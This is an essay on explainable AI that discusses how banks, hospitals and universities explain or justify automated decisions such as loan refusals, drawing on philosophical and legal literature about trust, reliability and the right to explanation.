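# After-the-fact justification of AI decisions and rational trust

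## What it means to explain a machine's decision afterwards

After-the-fact justification of an AI decision means giving reasons for a computer system's output after it has been produced. Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use such systems to decide who gets something, such as a loan or a job, and somebody then has to answer "why?" Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build tools to produce answers. Lawyers and philosophers argue about what those answers are worth, partly because "why?" can mean several different things.

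Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses a model, which here means a program fitted to the records of past borrowers, to calculate a score from the facts on her application. Each item of information the model uses is a feature. The features that matter in her case are her low income and one missed payment on an earlier debt. She scores 30. The bank lends only to people who score at least 50, its threshold, so it turns her down.

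The model computed the 30, but people at the bank picked the 50, and they could have picked 25. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loan example and makes the related point that most "decision tools" produce recommendations, which someone then turns into a decision. Even a complete account of the model would therefore explain only part of the refusal.

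The model may also be a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. Both kinds look the same to an applicant, but they call for different remedies. A company can disclose a secret formula, but disclosing a neural network with millions of parameters would barely help anyone understand it.

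### Four things the applicant might be asking

When she asks the bank why, she could want to know any of these:

- how the system works in general
- what produced her score of 30
- whether the refusal is right
- what would change it

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a longer list of nine categories of question that users might ask an AI system, and tried it out on 20 designers at IBM. The categories include how the system works, why it gave a certain prediction, and what would have to change for it to give another. None covers whether a particular prediction is right. The closest, performance, concerns the model as a whole. This gap arose because Liao and colleagues built most of the list from the questions that existing explanation methods could answer. Those methods therefore help least with whether the prediction is right, which is probably what the applicant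 cares about most.

Suppose the bank truthfully answers that income carries more weight than anything else in its model. That is a global explanation, an account of how the system behaves across all cases. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that such an explanation may reveal little about one person's case. For example, a credit-scoring model can give income half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular application. A common way of computing the global ranking also removes the direction of each feature's effect. Tajouri and colleagues describe the method as taking each feature's contribution in every case, dropping the plus or minus sign, and averaging. In their made-up figures, recent defaults score 0.55, income 0.35 and employment 0.22. An applicant can't tell from those numbers whether her income counted for or against her.

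A local explanation concerns a single case. Here it would identify her low income and missed payment as what lowered the score and, with some arithmetic, show how much each contributed. This explains what produced the 30, but it doesn't settle whether the refusal is right, because it takes the inputs as given, and the missed payment might be a clerical error. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a real case. A system for deciding who gets a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. Tracing the output back to "no foot problems" would explain it correctly, even though that entry misrepresented the person's condition.

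"Right" is also ambiguous. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes a decision that misjudges the actual outcome from one that misjudges what the features warrant. The bank might have been wrong about the applicant because she would have repaid the loan in full. Her low income and missed payment might still warrant a score of 30 if too many people with that record default.

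A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. Huang and Grote (2026) give a standard example in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, in which the bank would have approved the loan "if income were $5,000 higher." Such an explanation can be true and still mislead the applicant about what produced the score. A higher income may outweigh the missed payment, so the explanation can mention income alone even when the missed payment lowered the score most. It also encourages the applicant to accept the refusal and try again later, which is poor advice if the refusal was a mistake.

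Showing that the refusal was right also doesn't explain how the model reached it. If a second loan officer reviews her file by hand and agrees that the bank shouldn't lend, she has learned nothing about how the model got to 30.

People don't reliably notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on a standard home-credit dataset, recast the task as a request for a higher credit card limit, and showed nine interviewees three local explanations of the network's scores. The interviewees generally understood what the charts contained, but when questions went beyond the charts, they often made up an answer without realising it. Some looked at a curve showing how the score changes as one feature varies, and took its shape as evidence of how important that feature was. More explanations, in a dashboard or through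 a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. In an online study with 316 people, a chatbot did help when it first spelled out what the current explanation could not support and only then supplied another one. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the error is, but they make it doubtful that a bank can fix a misunderstanding by sending more charts.

### Explaining and justifying

Whether the refusal is right is a different sort of question from the others, because no description of the model settles it. The literature marks the difference with two words. An explanation, for Tajouri and colleagues, reports what actually happened in the process that led to the decision. A justification offers reasons for finding the decision acceptable. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the line in much the same place: a justification gives the reasons why a decision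 is good and need not describe how anyone, or anything, arrived at it. (Huang and Grote use the word more broadly, for the defence of using a model at all, which a bank could offer before anybody applied.)

In one of Tajouri and colleagues' examples, a bank tells an applicant that her income is too low to cover the monthly instalments safely. This is an explanation, but she can still ask who decided what counts as safe and why she should accept it. The bank offers a justification when it cites a credit policy that aims to keep borrowers out of debts they can't repay, and the statistics and regulatory guidelines behind the cut-off.

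Explanation and justification can exist without each other. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers, an example from *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, can explain every choice perfectly but justify none of them. Conversely, Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company defends the rule as support for the local economy. That is a respectable reason, but it may have had nothing to do with the rule, which also screens out people from poorer and more ethnically diverse areas.

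Górski holds that bank customers need a justification, and that technical explanation alone does little for them. The comparison is with a court, where people expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired. This seems right about what a useful answer looks like, but it depends on other people being able to check the judge's argument against the case file and the law. The hiring company's story has the same form, but it is worth very little without such a check.

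Researchers also disagree about what makes a justification succeed. Hénin and Le Métayer, whose work Tajouri and colleagues discuss, require an external standard such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues drop that requirement and ask whether the recipient can endorse the reasons after proper argument. Their test is riskier for someone deciding whether to trust a refusal, because a skilled speaker can win acceptance for a bad decision.

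### Readable models and second-hand accounts

How well the bank can explain a decision depends on the model it uses. An interpretable model is simple enough for a trained person to follow directly, such as a formula that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments. A loan officer could work out the applicant's score of 30 on paper, and the working would be the explanation. If the model is a black box, the bank needs a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the output, usually by a separate method. One well-known method, LIME, makes small changes to the application, records the black box's score for each altered version, and fits a simple formula to the results. The explanation the applicant receives describes this formula rather than the black box itself.

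Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a second formula. If the formula matched the black box everywhere, the bank could use the formula alone. Otherwise, some of the explanations are false and nobody can be sure which. Rudin adds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, which includes most loan files. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS.

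Buijsman (2023) replies in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that some tools don't try to imitate the model. A counterfactual is accurate but limited, since it identifies only the smallest change, on a chosen measure of distance, that flips the output. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also criticise post hoc methods, but they reply that interpretable models are doubtful replacements for opaque ones when the data are text or images, where an equally good simple model is hard to find and may not exist. Neither reply is much help to a lender that decides on a handful of figures per applicant. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, although they value the readability mainly for their own developers.

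A readable model can still be a bad one, of course. The sneaker rule is about as interpretable as a rule can get.

### Who is asking

The applicant has to decide whether to accept the refusal, contest it, or change something about her finances. To decide, she needs plain language and facts about her own file, including any the bank might have got wrong.

The loan officer who sees the 30 on a screen instead needs some sign, before the letter goes out, of whether this is one of the cases where the model goes wrong. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes such professionals as buffers between an AI system's recommendations and more vulnerable people, with physicians as the main example. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) counts the human operator, who may have to approve every output before anyone acts on it, among the main audiences for explanations.

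Courts and regulators want evidence that the bank followed the rules. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may demand explanations that show compliance, often with rigorous documentation. A chart of one woman's score is a small part of that evidence.

Many of the available tools don't suit any of these people especially well because, according to Górski, their makers designed them for developers looking for bugs and biases. In one study Górski cites, researchers showed lawyers texts in which software had marked the fragments that mattered most to its classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure how to interpret the marked fragments.

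France's university admissions platform, Parcoursup, has the same problem on a national scale. Tajouri and colleagues put the number of formal appeals at around 23,000 a year. The education ministry's technical assistance concentrates on the design of the algorithm, but even a correct account of the matching procedure does not address applicants' concerns. Applicants want to know whether a given course was a sensible choice for their list, and rejected students with good grades object that merit should have earned them a place.

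The burden of proof also falls unevenly. Huang and Grote observe that developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable overall, which takes people with statistical training. Someone who contests a decision to refuse her has to find the error herself.

In the bank example, the loan officer tells the applicant that her income is low and that she missed a payment, and both things are true. Does this after-the-fact answer give good grounds for trusting the decision? Some of the philosophers Buijsman discusses think that trust should rest on how reliable a system is and doesn't require an explanation. Buijsman thinks their arguments fall short, partly because decisions made for the wrong reasons can do real damage. A rough test of the explanation is whether the applicant would have heard anything different if the bank had been wrong about her. Xuan and colleagues trained a network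 that was 73% accurate, so about one in four of its predictions was wrong, and the same software could draw the same kind of chart for the wrong predictions as for the right ones.

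## Justifying a decision before it is made and after

A bank can defend its lending model before anyone applies by showing that the model separates people who repay from people who don't. This is an ex ante justification, which gives grounds for using a system on a kind of case before any particular case comes up. An ex post justification comes after a decision and gives grounds for thinking that particular decision is right. Some philosophers think a good enough ex ante justification makes an ex post one unnecessary, and they have a strong case, especially in medicine.

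### Timing and object

The same two terms also sort explanations. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, crossed the timing of an explanation with its object. The object can be system functionality, which adds a system's purpose and expected consequences to what a global explanation covers, or a specific decision, as in a local explanation. They wanted to show that European data protection law promised people less than many commentators had claimed, a reading that other scholars soon disputed. For a loan, their scheme looks like this:

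| | Before the decision (ex ante) | After the decision (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **How the system works** | The kinds of data the bank uses and what the score is for | The same account, with any changes to the model since |
| **Why this decision** | Empty, according to Wachter and colleagues | The applicant's score, the features that counted in her case and their weights |

One cell is empty more because models are opaque than because it is logically impossible to know a decision's rationale before the decision is made. Wachter and colleagues give the logical reason, but they allow that people can in principle predict the rationale if a model is simple and its owner discloses it fully. If the bank had published its points table, the woman who scored 30 could have worked out before applying that her income and missed payment would lead to a rejection.

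An explanation given after a decision may still contain nothing specific to that decision. *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (Kim and Routledge, 2022) describes the case of David and Jamie Hansson, a married couple who applied for Apple's credit card in 2019. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, stated that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. The bank could have made that statement before the couple applied, because it described the system in general and did not explain Jamie Hansson's limit.

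Some computer scientists use "ex ante" and "ex post" differently. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) calls an approach ex ante if it builds a model that people can read, and ex post if it uses a second model to make sense of the first. By that definition, a printout from a readable scorecard is ex ante even if the applicant gets it a month after her refusal. Lawyers and philosophers use the terms only for timing, so they would call the same printout ex post.

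### The case for settling the matter in advance

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert is matching the bird against a large store of knowledge, which is a reliable way to identify birds. Under reliabilism, only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert couldn't describe the mental steps involved.

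With a well-tested model in place of the expert, the argument for accepting a loan refusal runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if nobody can say how the process works.
2. The bank's model is such a process, and tests can show that it is.
3. The new applicant is the kind of case on which the bank tested the model.
4. So the bank is justified in believing what the model predicts about her, with or without an explanation.

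Judging whether a new case resembles the tested ones is harder than it looks. In another of Smart and colleagues' examples, dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. This works well around water, but oil polarises light far more strongly, so a dragonfly that meets a pool of oil lands in it and gets stuck. Hospitals can make a similar mistake. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. However well it worked in the United States, only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark came close to what the local doctors thought best.

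Showing that a model is reliable also takes more than a high score on a test. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the first network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán nevertheless argues that no one was justified in believing its classifications, because the network had no connection with anything that psychologists, lawyers or criminologists know about why people offend or how a society decides what counts as a crime.

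Durán therefore considers more kinds of evidence for reliability in his own theory, computational reliabilism. Some are technical, such as how the developers collected the data, tested the system and dealt with errors. Others are how well the system fits with established science and how expert its builders are. The rest come from open debate about the system's results. When a drug-search system called BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug could expose some patients to further infections, such as herpes. The developers largely accepted this, and the dispute helped establish how far anyone could rely on the system.

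A bank could submit to the same inspection by showing its error rates on past borrowers, its reasons for thinking that income and missed payments are relevant to repayment, and reviews by outside experts. But Durán concedes that these indicators can conflict and doesn't rank them, so a bank with good test results and bad reviews could cite only the test results.

### What doctors accept without explanation

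Medicine has good examples of justified trust in treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Experience and, later, controlled trials justified these prescriptions.

Explanations have a much worse record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they had a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although researchers could usually explain why each one should work.

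For AI too, a tested result can be better evidence than a plausible mechanism. If so, a hospital that chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because its doctors can follow the reasoning will miss illnesses that the other system would have caught. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that several authors think this preference may be a "lethal prejudice", and they defend interpretable systems against the charge. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adapts the results of a trial to an older patient with two other diseases relies on experience that nobody can fully spell out or check.

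Someone who cares only about accuracy might still want explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of a black-box system can make doctors and the system more accurate together. Experiments would have to test this claim, but if it is true, accuracy and explanation need not conflict.

A harder case for the medical argument is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk, and that rated people with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically correct because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and more of them survived as a result. As defenders of opaque systems point out, the network was right about who would die under the usual care, and a hospital would go wrong only by using it to decide who needed care. But further tests on the same hospitals' records would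 not have revealed this danger, since the asthmatic patients in those records survived as well. Somebody had to notice that asthma lowered the risk score and know enough medicine to see why.

The comparison with drugs also fails when the decision is a refusal. A drug trial follows the patients who didn't get the drug as well as those who did, but a bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make this point about hiring, where employers observe performance mainly among the people they hired. A good record with past employees doesn't automatically support a judgement about the kind of applicant the employer has always turned away. They contrast this with software that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and ophthalmologists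 can grade the images the software passes as healthy as well as the ones it flags. The ex ante case is therefore much stronger for this software than for loan decisions.

### Reliable and still open to challenge

Smart and colleagues accept much of the reliabilist argument. They think complaints that nobody understands a model are probably misplaced if the only issue is whether to believe its output. They object to what people then do with the output. Keeping someone in prison longer because of a risk score needs a moral justification, which requires that the prisoner can contest the decision and that somebody is answerable for it. A prisoner can't explain extenuating circumstances to a risk score. And a well-established rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners doesn't explain why a particular prisoner is likely to be re-arrested.

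Part of this has little to do with opacity. A points table that anyone can read also rests on group statistics, and nobody can reason with one either. The prisoner has no one who can listen and change the outcome, so Smart and colleagues want carefully designed human processes around the model, which they call a moral "wrapper". Opacity doesn't seem to prevent people from challenging a model's inputs, though they suggest it does. A bank can show an applicant the income it has on file even if nobody can follow what the model does with it.

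Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, think that an institution can do much of the moral work in advance. They want it to publish what the public needs in order to judge the system:

- its goals, including moral limits such as fairness
- how the designers turned those goals into something measurable
- how well the system performs, and how the designers tested it
- proof that the institution applies the same model to everyone

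They call this design publicity. In their main example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists, and the vendor discloses that it treats turning away an innocent fan as exactly as bad as letting in a terrorist. Security experts could object to that weighting before the system is used, whereas explaining to one fan why he was turned away would not reveal it. Design publicity is also better than an explanation of one output at exposing indirect discrimination, which can be invisible in a single case. If postcodes act as a proxy for race in a lending model, the pattern appears only across many decisions, and a refused applicant can't find it in her own file.

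Loi and colleagues go further and hold that if the goals and performance are justifiable and the institution applies the model consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, even the refusal of a loan to someone who would have repaid it. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that outcomes are just when they come from just institutions run impartially. An arbitrary exception would be unjust, as in their example of a hospital that allots scarce life-saving treatment by lottery until the head physician's son needs it and the person in charge skips the lottery. A bank that keeps retraining its model raises a milder version of the problem, because it may refuse in June someone it would have accepted in May. They would require the bank to announce such changes and justify them by a considerable gain in performance.

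### A thousand refusals

Suppose a bank has refused 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 700 would have defaulted. It was wrong about the other 300, who would have repaid.

The policy may still be sensible. If a default costs the bank $5,000 on average and a repaid loan earns it $1,000, lending to all 1,000 would lose $3.5 million on the defaulters and earn $300,000 from the rest. On these figures, the bank loses money on average when it lends to anyone whose risk of default is above one in six. It could publish this calculation in advance, and a reasonable applicant might well accept the rule.

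She would still know very little about her own refusal. Validation, which means testing the model on cases with known outcomes, can at best give each of the 1,000 the same 30% chance that the bank was wrong about them, without identifying the 300 it was wrong about. Smaller groups help only up to a point, because even if the bank calculated a separate figure for people who scored exactly 30, everyone in that group would share it. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that aggregate success is not enough to warrant a serious judgement about one person, who may resemble the reference group in everything on record but differ in something unrecorded.

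The bank doesn't even know the 30% figure, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them anyway. Lending to a random sample of 100 would give an estimate accurate to within about nine percentage points, at an expected cost of $320,000.

Now somebody checks the files and finds that a clerk entered the wrong income in 50 of them, for example by typing $24,000 instead of $42,000. With the right income, each of these 50 people would have scored 58, above the bank's threshold of 50, and nine in ten people with that score repay. For each of them, the chance that the bank was wrong rises from 30% to 90%, and the bank has a specific reason to reverse its decision. The check finds no errors in the other 950 files. Of the 300 people who would have repaid, 45 were among the 50, which leaves 255 among the other 950, so for everyone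 else the chance of a mistake drops only from 30% to about 27%.

An inquiry after the event can therefore give very good grounds in a few cases but leave most of the bank's mistakes uncorrected. No check of the files will find the 255, because their files are accurate and look just like those of people who default. Loi and colleagues' argument fits them fairly well, since the bank judged them on true information by a defensible rule and had no better basis for its decision.

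The argument doesn't apply to the 50 applicants. Consistency means treating identical cases identically, but the bank treated an applicant with an income of $42,000 differently from others with that income. Correcting her file would mean applying the rule to her properly for the first time. The five who would have defaulted have the same complaint, although the mistake happened to save the bank money. Loi and colleagues think it is technically feasible to prove that an institution has followed its rules even when the model is a black box. Such a proof would show that the bank ran the same model on every file, but the files could still contain errors.

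Circumstances that no file records are harder to handle. The applicant may have missed her payment because she was in hospital, for example. If the bank considers such an explanation only from her, it has done what the hospital did for the head physician's son. Loi and colleagues point out that if the bank makes an exception for everyone who asks, the model no longer achieves the goals that justified it. The bank could hear everyone and require evidence, but then a loan officer has to weigh the evidence and may be a worse judge of risk than the model. Mukundan and colleagues observe that employers who replace a score with interviews have to validate the interviews too.

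None of this requires much insight into the model. To resolve the income error, the bank can rerun the model with the correct figure and check the result, even if the model is a black box. An explanation is useful earlier, for finding the error. If the applicant learns from it that low income lowered her score, and it really did, she knows to check the income entry.

### Consent to what nobody can foresee

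Kim and Routledge defend a right to an explanation after a decision is made with a different argument, which starts from informed consent. When someone lets a company use her data, she consents on the basis of some explanation of how it will be used. On the traditional view, her consent is valid only if that explanation leaves her reasonably well informed. If the system keeps learning from new data, the explanation often can't inform her that well, because the company itself may not know which data the system will use or what it will infer from them.

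Their solution draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on consent in medicine. A company that asks for consent under such uncertainty is inviting trust, much as someone does by making a promise. It commits itself to playing by the rules in situations that neither side can foresee. The person who consents needs some evidence of that commitment, and Kim and Routledge find it in the company's readiness to explain itself later. Their argument has two premises:

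1. Consent to algorithmic decision-making, especially to unpredictable uses of data, is incomplete without an assurance of trust.
2. A company's readiness to respect a right to ex post explanation is unique in helping to give that assurance.

They conclude that such a right uniquely helps to complete informed consent.

The right to an explanation has two forms, one of which is remedial. People whom a system has harmed or wronged can claim a remedial explanation because they need to know who is responsible and what needs to be put right, and because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened. For a simple scorecard, this could mean multiplying each feature's weight by the applicant's value for that feature and reporting the largest results.

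Everyone else whose data the company uses can claim an updating explanation. Kim and Routledge compare them to a surgical patient who should be able to veto later research on her removed tissue if nobody had planned that research at the time of the surgery. A web user who clicks on pictures of traffic lights to prove she is human may be helping to train military drones, and she might want to stop if she knew. Trust ought to change with the evidence, so people need to keep receiving evidence.

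The weakest part of the argument is the claim that only a readiness to explain can show a company's commitment. A company could also show it by submitting to outside audits, paying compensation promptly or letting people withdraw their data. Kim and Routledge themselves describe the readiness to explain as a fitting sign of commitment but "perhaps not exhaustive". They also suggest that a government could hold a right to explanation on the public's behalf, much as American regulators vet drugs for patients. If other assurances would serve, consent under uncertainty requires some assurance, but not necessarily this one.

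Companies can also easily offer an explanation when nobody can check it. Goldman Sachs readily stated that gender played no part in its decisions. Warranted trust, which rests on evidence of trustworthiness, requires an answer that would be harder for a company to give if it were in the wrong.

The argument doesn't cover some of the people who most need an answer. Kim and Routledge concede that the right loses much of its justification where consent is unnecessary, or where an institution may justifiably do without it. A prisoner doesn't consent to a risk score, and someone who lives on welfare payments hardly chooses the software that checks them.

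A loan applicant does consent, and she knows roughly what the bank will do with her data. Suppose the bank also publishes a simple scorecard and uses her data for nothing else. She then has very little uncertainty about how it will judge her, so most of the case for an updating explanation disappears. But a clerk can still mistype her income, and she needs to hear about that just as much as before. Kim and Routledge can reply that clerical errors are unforeseeable too, and that she applied on the understanding that the bank would correct them. That reply is fair, but it bases the right on the possibility of error, which would support the prisoner's claim just as well.

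They are more convincing on why the two forms of the right belong together. Only people whom a system has harmed or wronged can claim a remedial explanation, and people can't tell whether they qualify without information. The 50 applicants with the wrong income on file have a good claim against the bank but don't know it. The bank doesn't know it either, so to reach those 50, it has to let all 1,000 applicants see what it has on file about them.

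## The reasons that produced a decision and the reasons that support it

An applicant who finds no mistake in her file can still ask for the bank's reasons, and "reasons" has two meanings. A motivating reason is a consideration that led to a decision. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it helped produce it.

Babic and colleagues show the difference with a man called John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease but can't be bothered to ask his doctor for a test. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. His wish for an easy test explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, because a doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. Now suppose that John is healthy and the local hospital is short of blood. The shortage is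 a good reason for him to donate, but it played no part in his decision.

Philosophers of science have an older, similar distinction. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which covers how someone arrives at a theory, from the context of justification, which covers the evidence and arguments that support it. A common example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is not evidence for the ring structure, but it doesn't count against it either, because chemists could test the idea with independent experiments.

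A bank can't run such a test on a loan it refused, so it can only offer arguments. The applicant then has to decide how far good arguments for the refusal make up for not knowing what caused it.

### Why justification might be enough

Babic and colleagues think that good arguments are what matters. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision is supposed to give the motivating reasons for it.
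2. Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP can't give those reasons for a black box, because they only approximate it with a simpler formula.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons, and people can give those without knowing what happened inside the model.
4. So people affected by black-box decisions should get justifications, and a model that is reliable and justifiable can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

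A model has no motives, of course. Its "motivating reasons" are just the features and calculations that produced the output.

The claim about post hoc methods rests on simple geometry. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. A formula that fits a black box near one applicant, Steve, will therefore have different weights from a formula that fits it near another applicant, Stacey. This proves that Steve's formula isn't the same as the black box, but it may still be useful to him. If the black box responds to a small change in his income as the formula predicts, he has learned something true about what produced his score, though perhaps not much.

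Babic and colleagues imagine a queue for kidneys in which an algorithm has placed Tom, who is Black, 57th out of 100. The first 50 places have all gone to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Even someone who can't inspect the algorithm can see that this ranking is hard to defend. A proper justification would be based on factors such as how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would add. It might also rule out any use of race, whatever the consequences.

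They then consider the possible defence that a coin toss decided each patient's place. They think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate kidneys, although it could be defensible for scarce vaccines in an emergency. But whether anyone tossed a coin is a fact about how the queue came about. (A fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10^29 tries, so Tom would be right to doubt that there was one.) If the only justification for a decision is that the procedure was fair, nobody can justify the decision without knowing what the procedure was.

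Babic and colleagues also compare justification to an appeal in court. An American appeals judge generally reviews the reasons that the trial judge gave and doesn't ask what else might have influenced her. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, but if her stated reasons are sound, her decision stands. Babic and colleagues allow an exception, in a footnote, for a judge who took a bribe.

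An appeals court accepts much of the trial judge's work without repeating it, such as her view of which witnesses were credible. That only makes sense if she was trying to get the facts right, and if she took a bribe, that is strong evidence that she wasn't. A loan officer who sees a score on a screen is in a similar position to the appeals court, because she can't redo the black box's calculations by hand. People who have to take part of a decision on trust need to know something about what caused it, although the cause would hardly matter for their purposes if they could check the decision completely.

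### Reasons that suit the listener

Someone who wants people to accept a decision can usually choose from several normative reasons. Tajouri and colleagues, who judge a justification by whether its recipient can endorse it, point out that a justification may appeal to a norm that nobody considered when designing the system. They add that such a justification can be more powerful if the norm is more widely shared. For example, a bank that set its lending threshold to maximise profit could defend it as a way to keep borrowers out of debt. This could be a good defence, because the threshold might really have that effect.

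Admissions to French Master's programmes show how a justification can conceal the way a decision was made. Tajouri and colleagues cite a book by Allouch and Espagnolo-Abadie, according to which the regulations forbid programmes to select candidates by their grades. The director of one law programme said that selection is based on grades anyway. On the national platform, the justification given for a rejection is that the candidate's level was "satisfactory", while the candidates who got in were "excellent".

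One student in the book wanted to become a notary and had done internships with notaries. Her academic record was very respectable, but a programme in notarial law rejected her, and she felt that nobody had considered her plans or experience. If the programme selected by grades, she was probably right. In that case, the true reason might also have given her grounds for an appeal, because the regulations forbid selection by grades, but the word "satisfactory" gave her none.

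Tajouri and colleagues conclude that only a genuine dialogue between the university and the candidate is likely to justify such refusals. That is a sensible aim, but it would take a lot of work, because a single department can receive between 500 and 1,000 requests for reasons. Universities sometimes answer with standard letters that their legal and academic departments drafted before anyone had read the complaint, so the letters can't contain much evidence about it.

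### A second model that writes the defence

In a hypothetical design called Justifiable AI, a black-box model makes a recommendation in each case, and a second model generates an argument that the recommendation is correct. The second model is trained on moral philosophy as well as the subject at hand. Its argument doesn't have to match how the black box reached the recommendation, and defenders of the design expect that it often won't.

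Babic and colleagues would rather have people decide which ethical principle should take priority. In their view, the facts that a model learns from can't settle that question. Surveys of public opinion can't settle it either, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

The defenders' main example makes the design look appealing. Dave has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but he would probably lose his appetite and get mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture in which shared meals are very important, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy food. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy because most patients would accept those side effects. A black-box system recommends palliative care instead, partly because of Dave's ethnicity.

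An accurate explanation would mention ethnicity, and Susan might take that as a sign of bias and ignore the recommendation. A good justification would draw her attention to how much food matters to Dave, which she had overlooked. The second model might have inferred this from his ethnicity alone, which is unreliable because plenty of people from food-loving cultures would prefer the extra years. But Susan can ask Dave instead of relying on the inference.

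The defenders also use a real case to argue that transparency can leave the most important question unanswered. A health-care system used an algorithm to decide which patients got extra resources. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the algorithm used expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Black patients use less health care than equally ill white patients, even when they have insurance. If a Black patient with five chronic illnesses and a white patient with three both had expected costs of $8,000, the algorithm would rate their needs as equal.

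The researchers could see how the algorithm calculated expected spending, and its estimates were accurate. But this didn't settle whether the resources were going to the right people. The algorithm was failing Black patients if the resources should go to those who need them most. The defenders suggest that expected spending might still be a fair measure if the aim is to help those who would benefit most, because people who use little health care may benefit less from being offered more. A hospital can't choose between these aims just by learning how the algorithm works.

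The defenders are right about that, but the case also counts against their design. A second model assigned to defend the algorithm's choices could have used the argument about benefit, and a busy hospital manager might have accepted it. The researchers found the problem by combining the fact that the algorithm predicted spending with data on how ill the patients were.

### Arguments for wrong answers

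The second model produces an argument whatever the black box recommends. If the black box had recommended chemotherapy for Dave, the second model could have generated an argument that mouth ulcers are a moderate harm to accept for a few years of life, which is what Susan already thought. A persuasive argument is therefore evidence for a recommendation only if the arguments for bad recommendations tend to be noticeably worse.

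Defenders of after-the-fact justification argue that any attempt to justify an unjustifiable decision must contain a mistake in the facts or the reasoning, which an expert can look for. They also cite evidence that language models generate more falsehoods when asked to defend a false claim.

This seems too optimistic. An argument can mislead by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. Some decisions also turn out badly even though the argument for them was sound. In the earlier loan example, 255 people would have repaid, but their accurate files looked just like those of people who default. An argument for refusing any of them could accurately cite her income, her missed payment and the default rate among people like her, and a careful expert would find nothing wrong with it.

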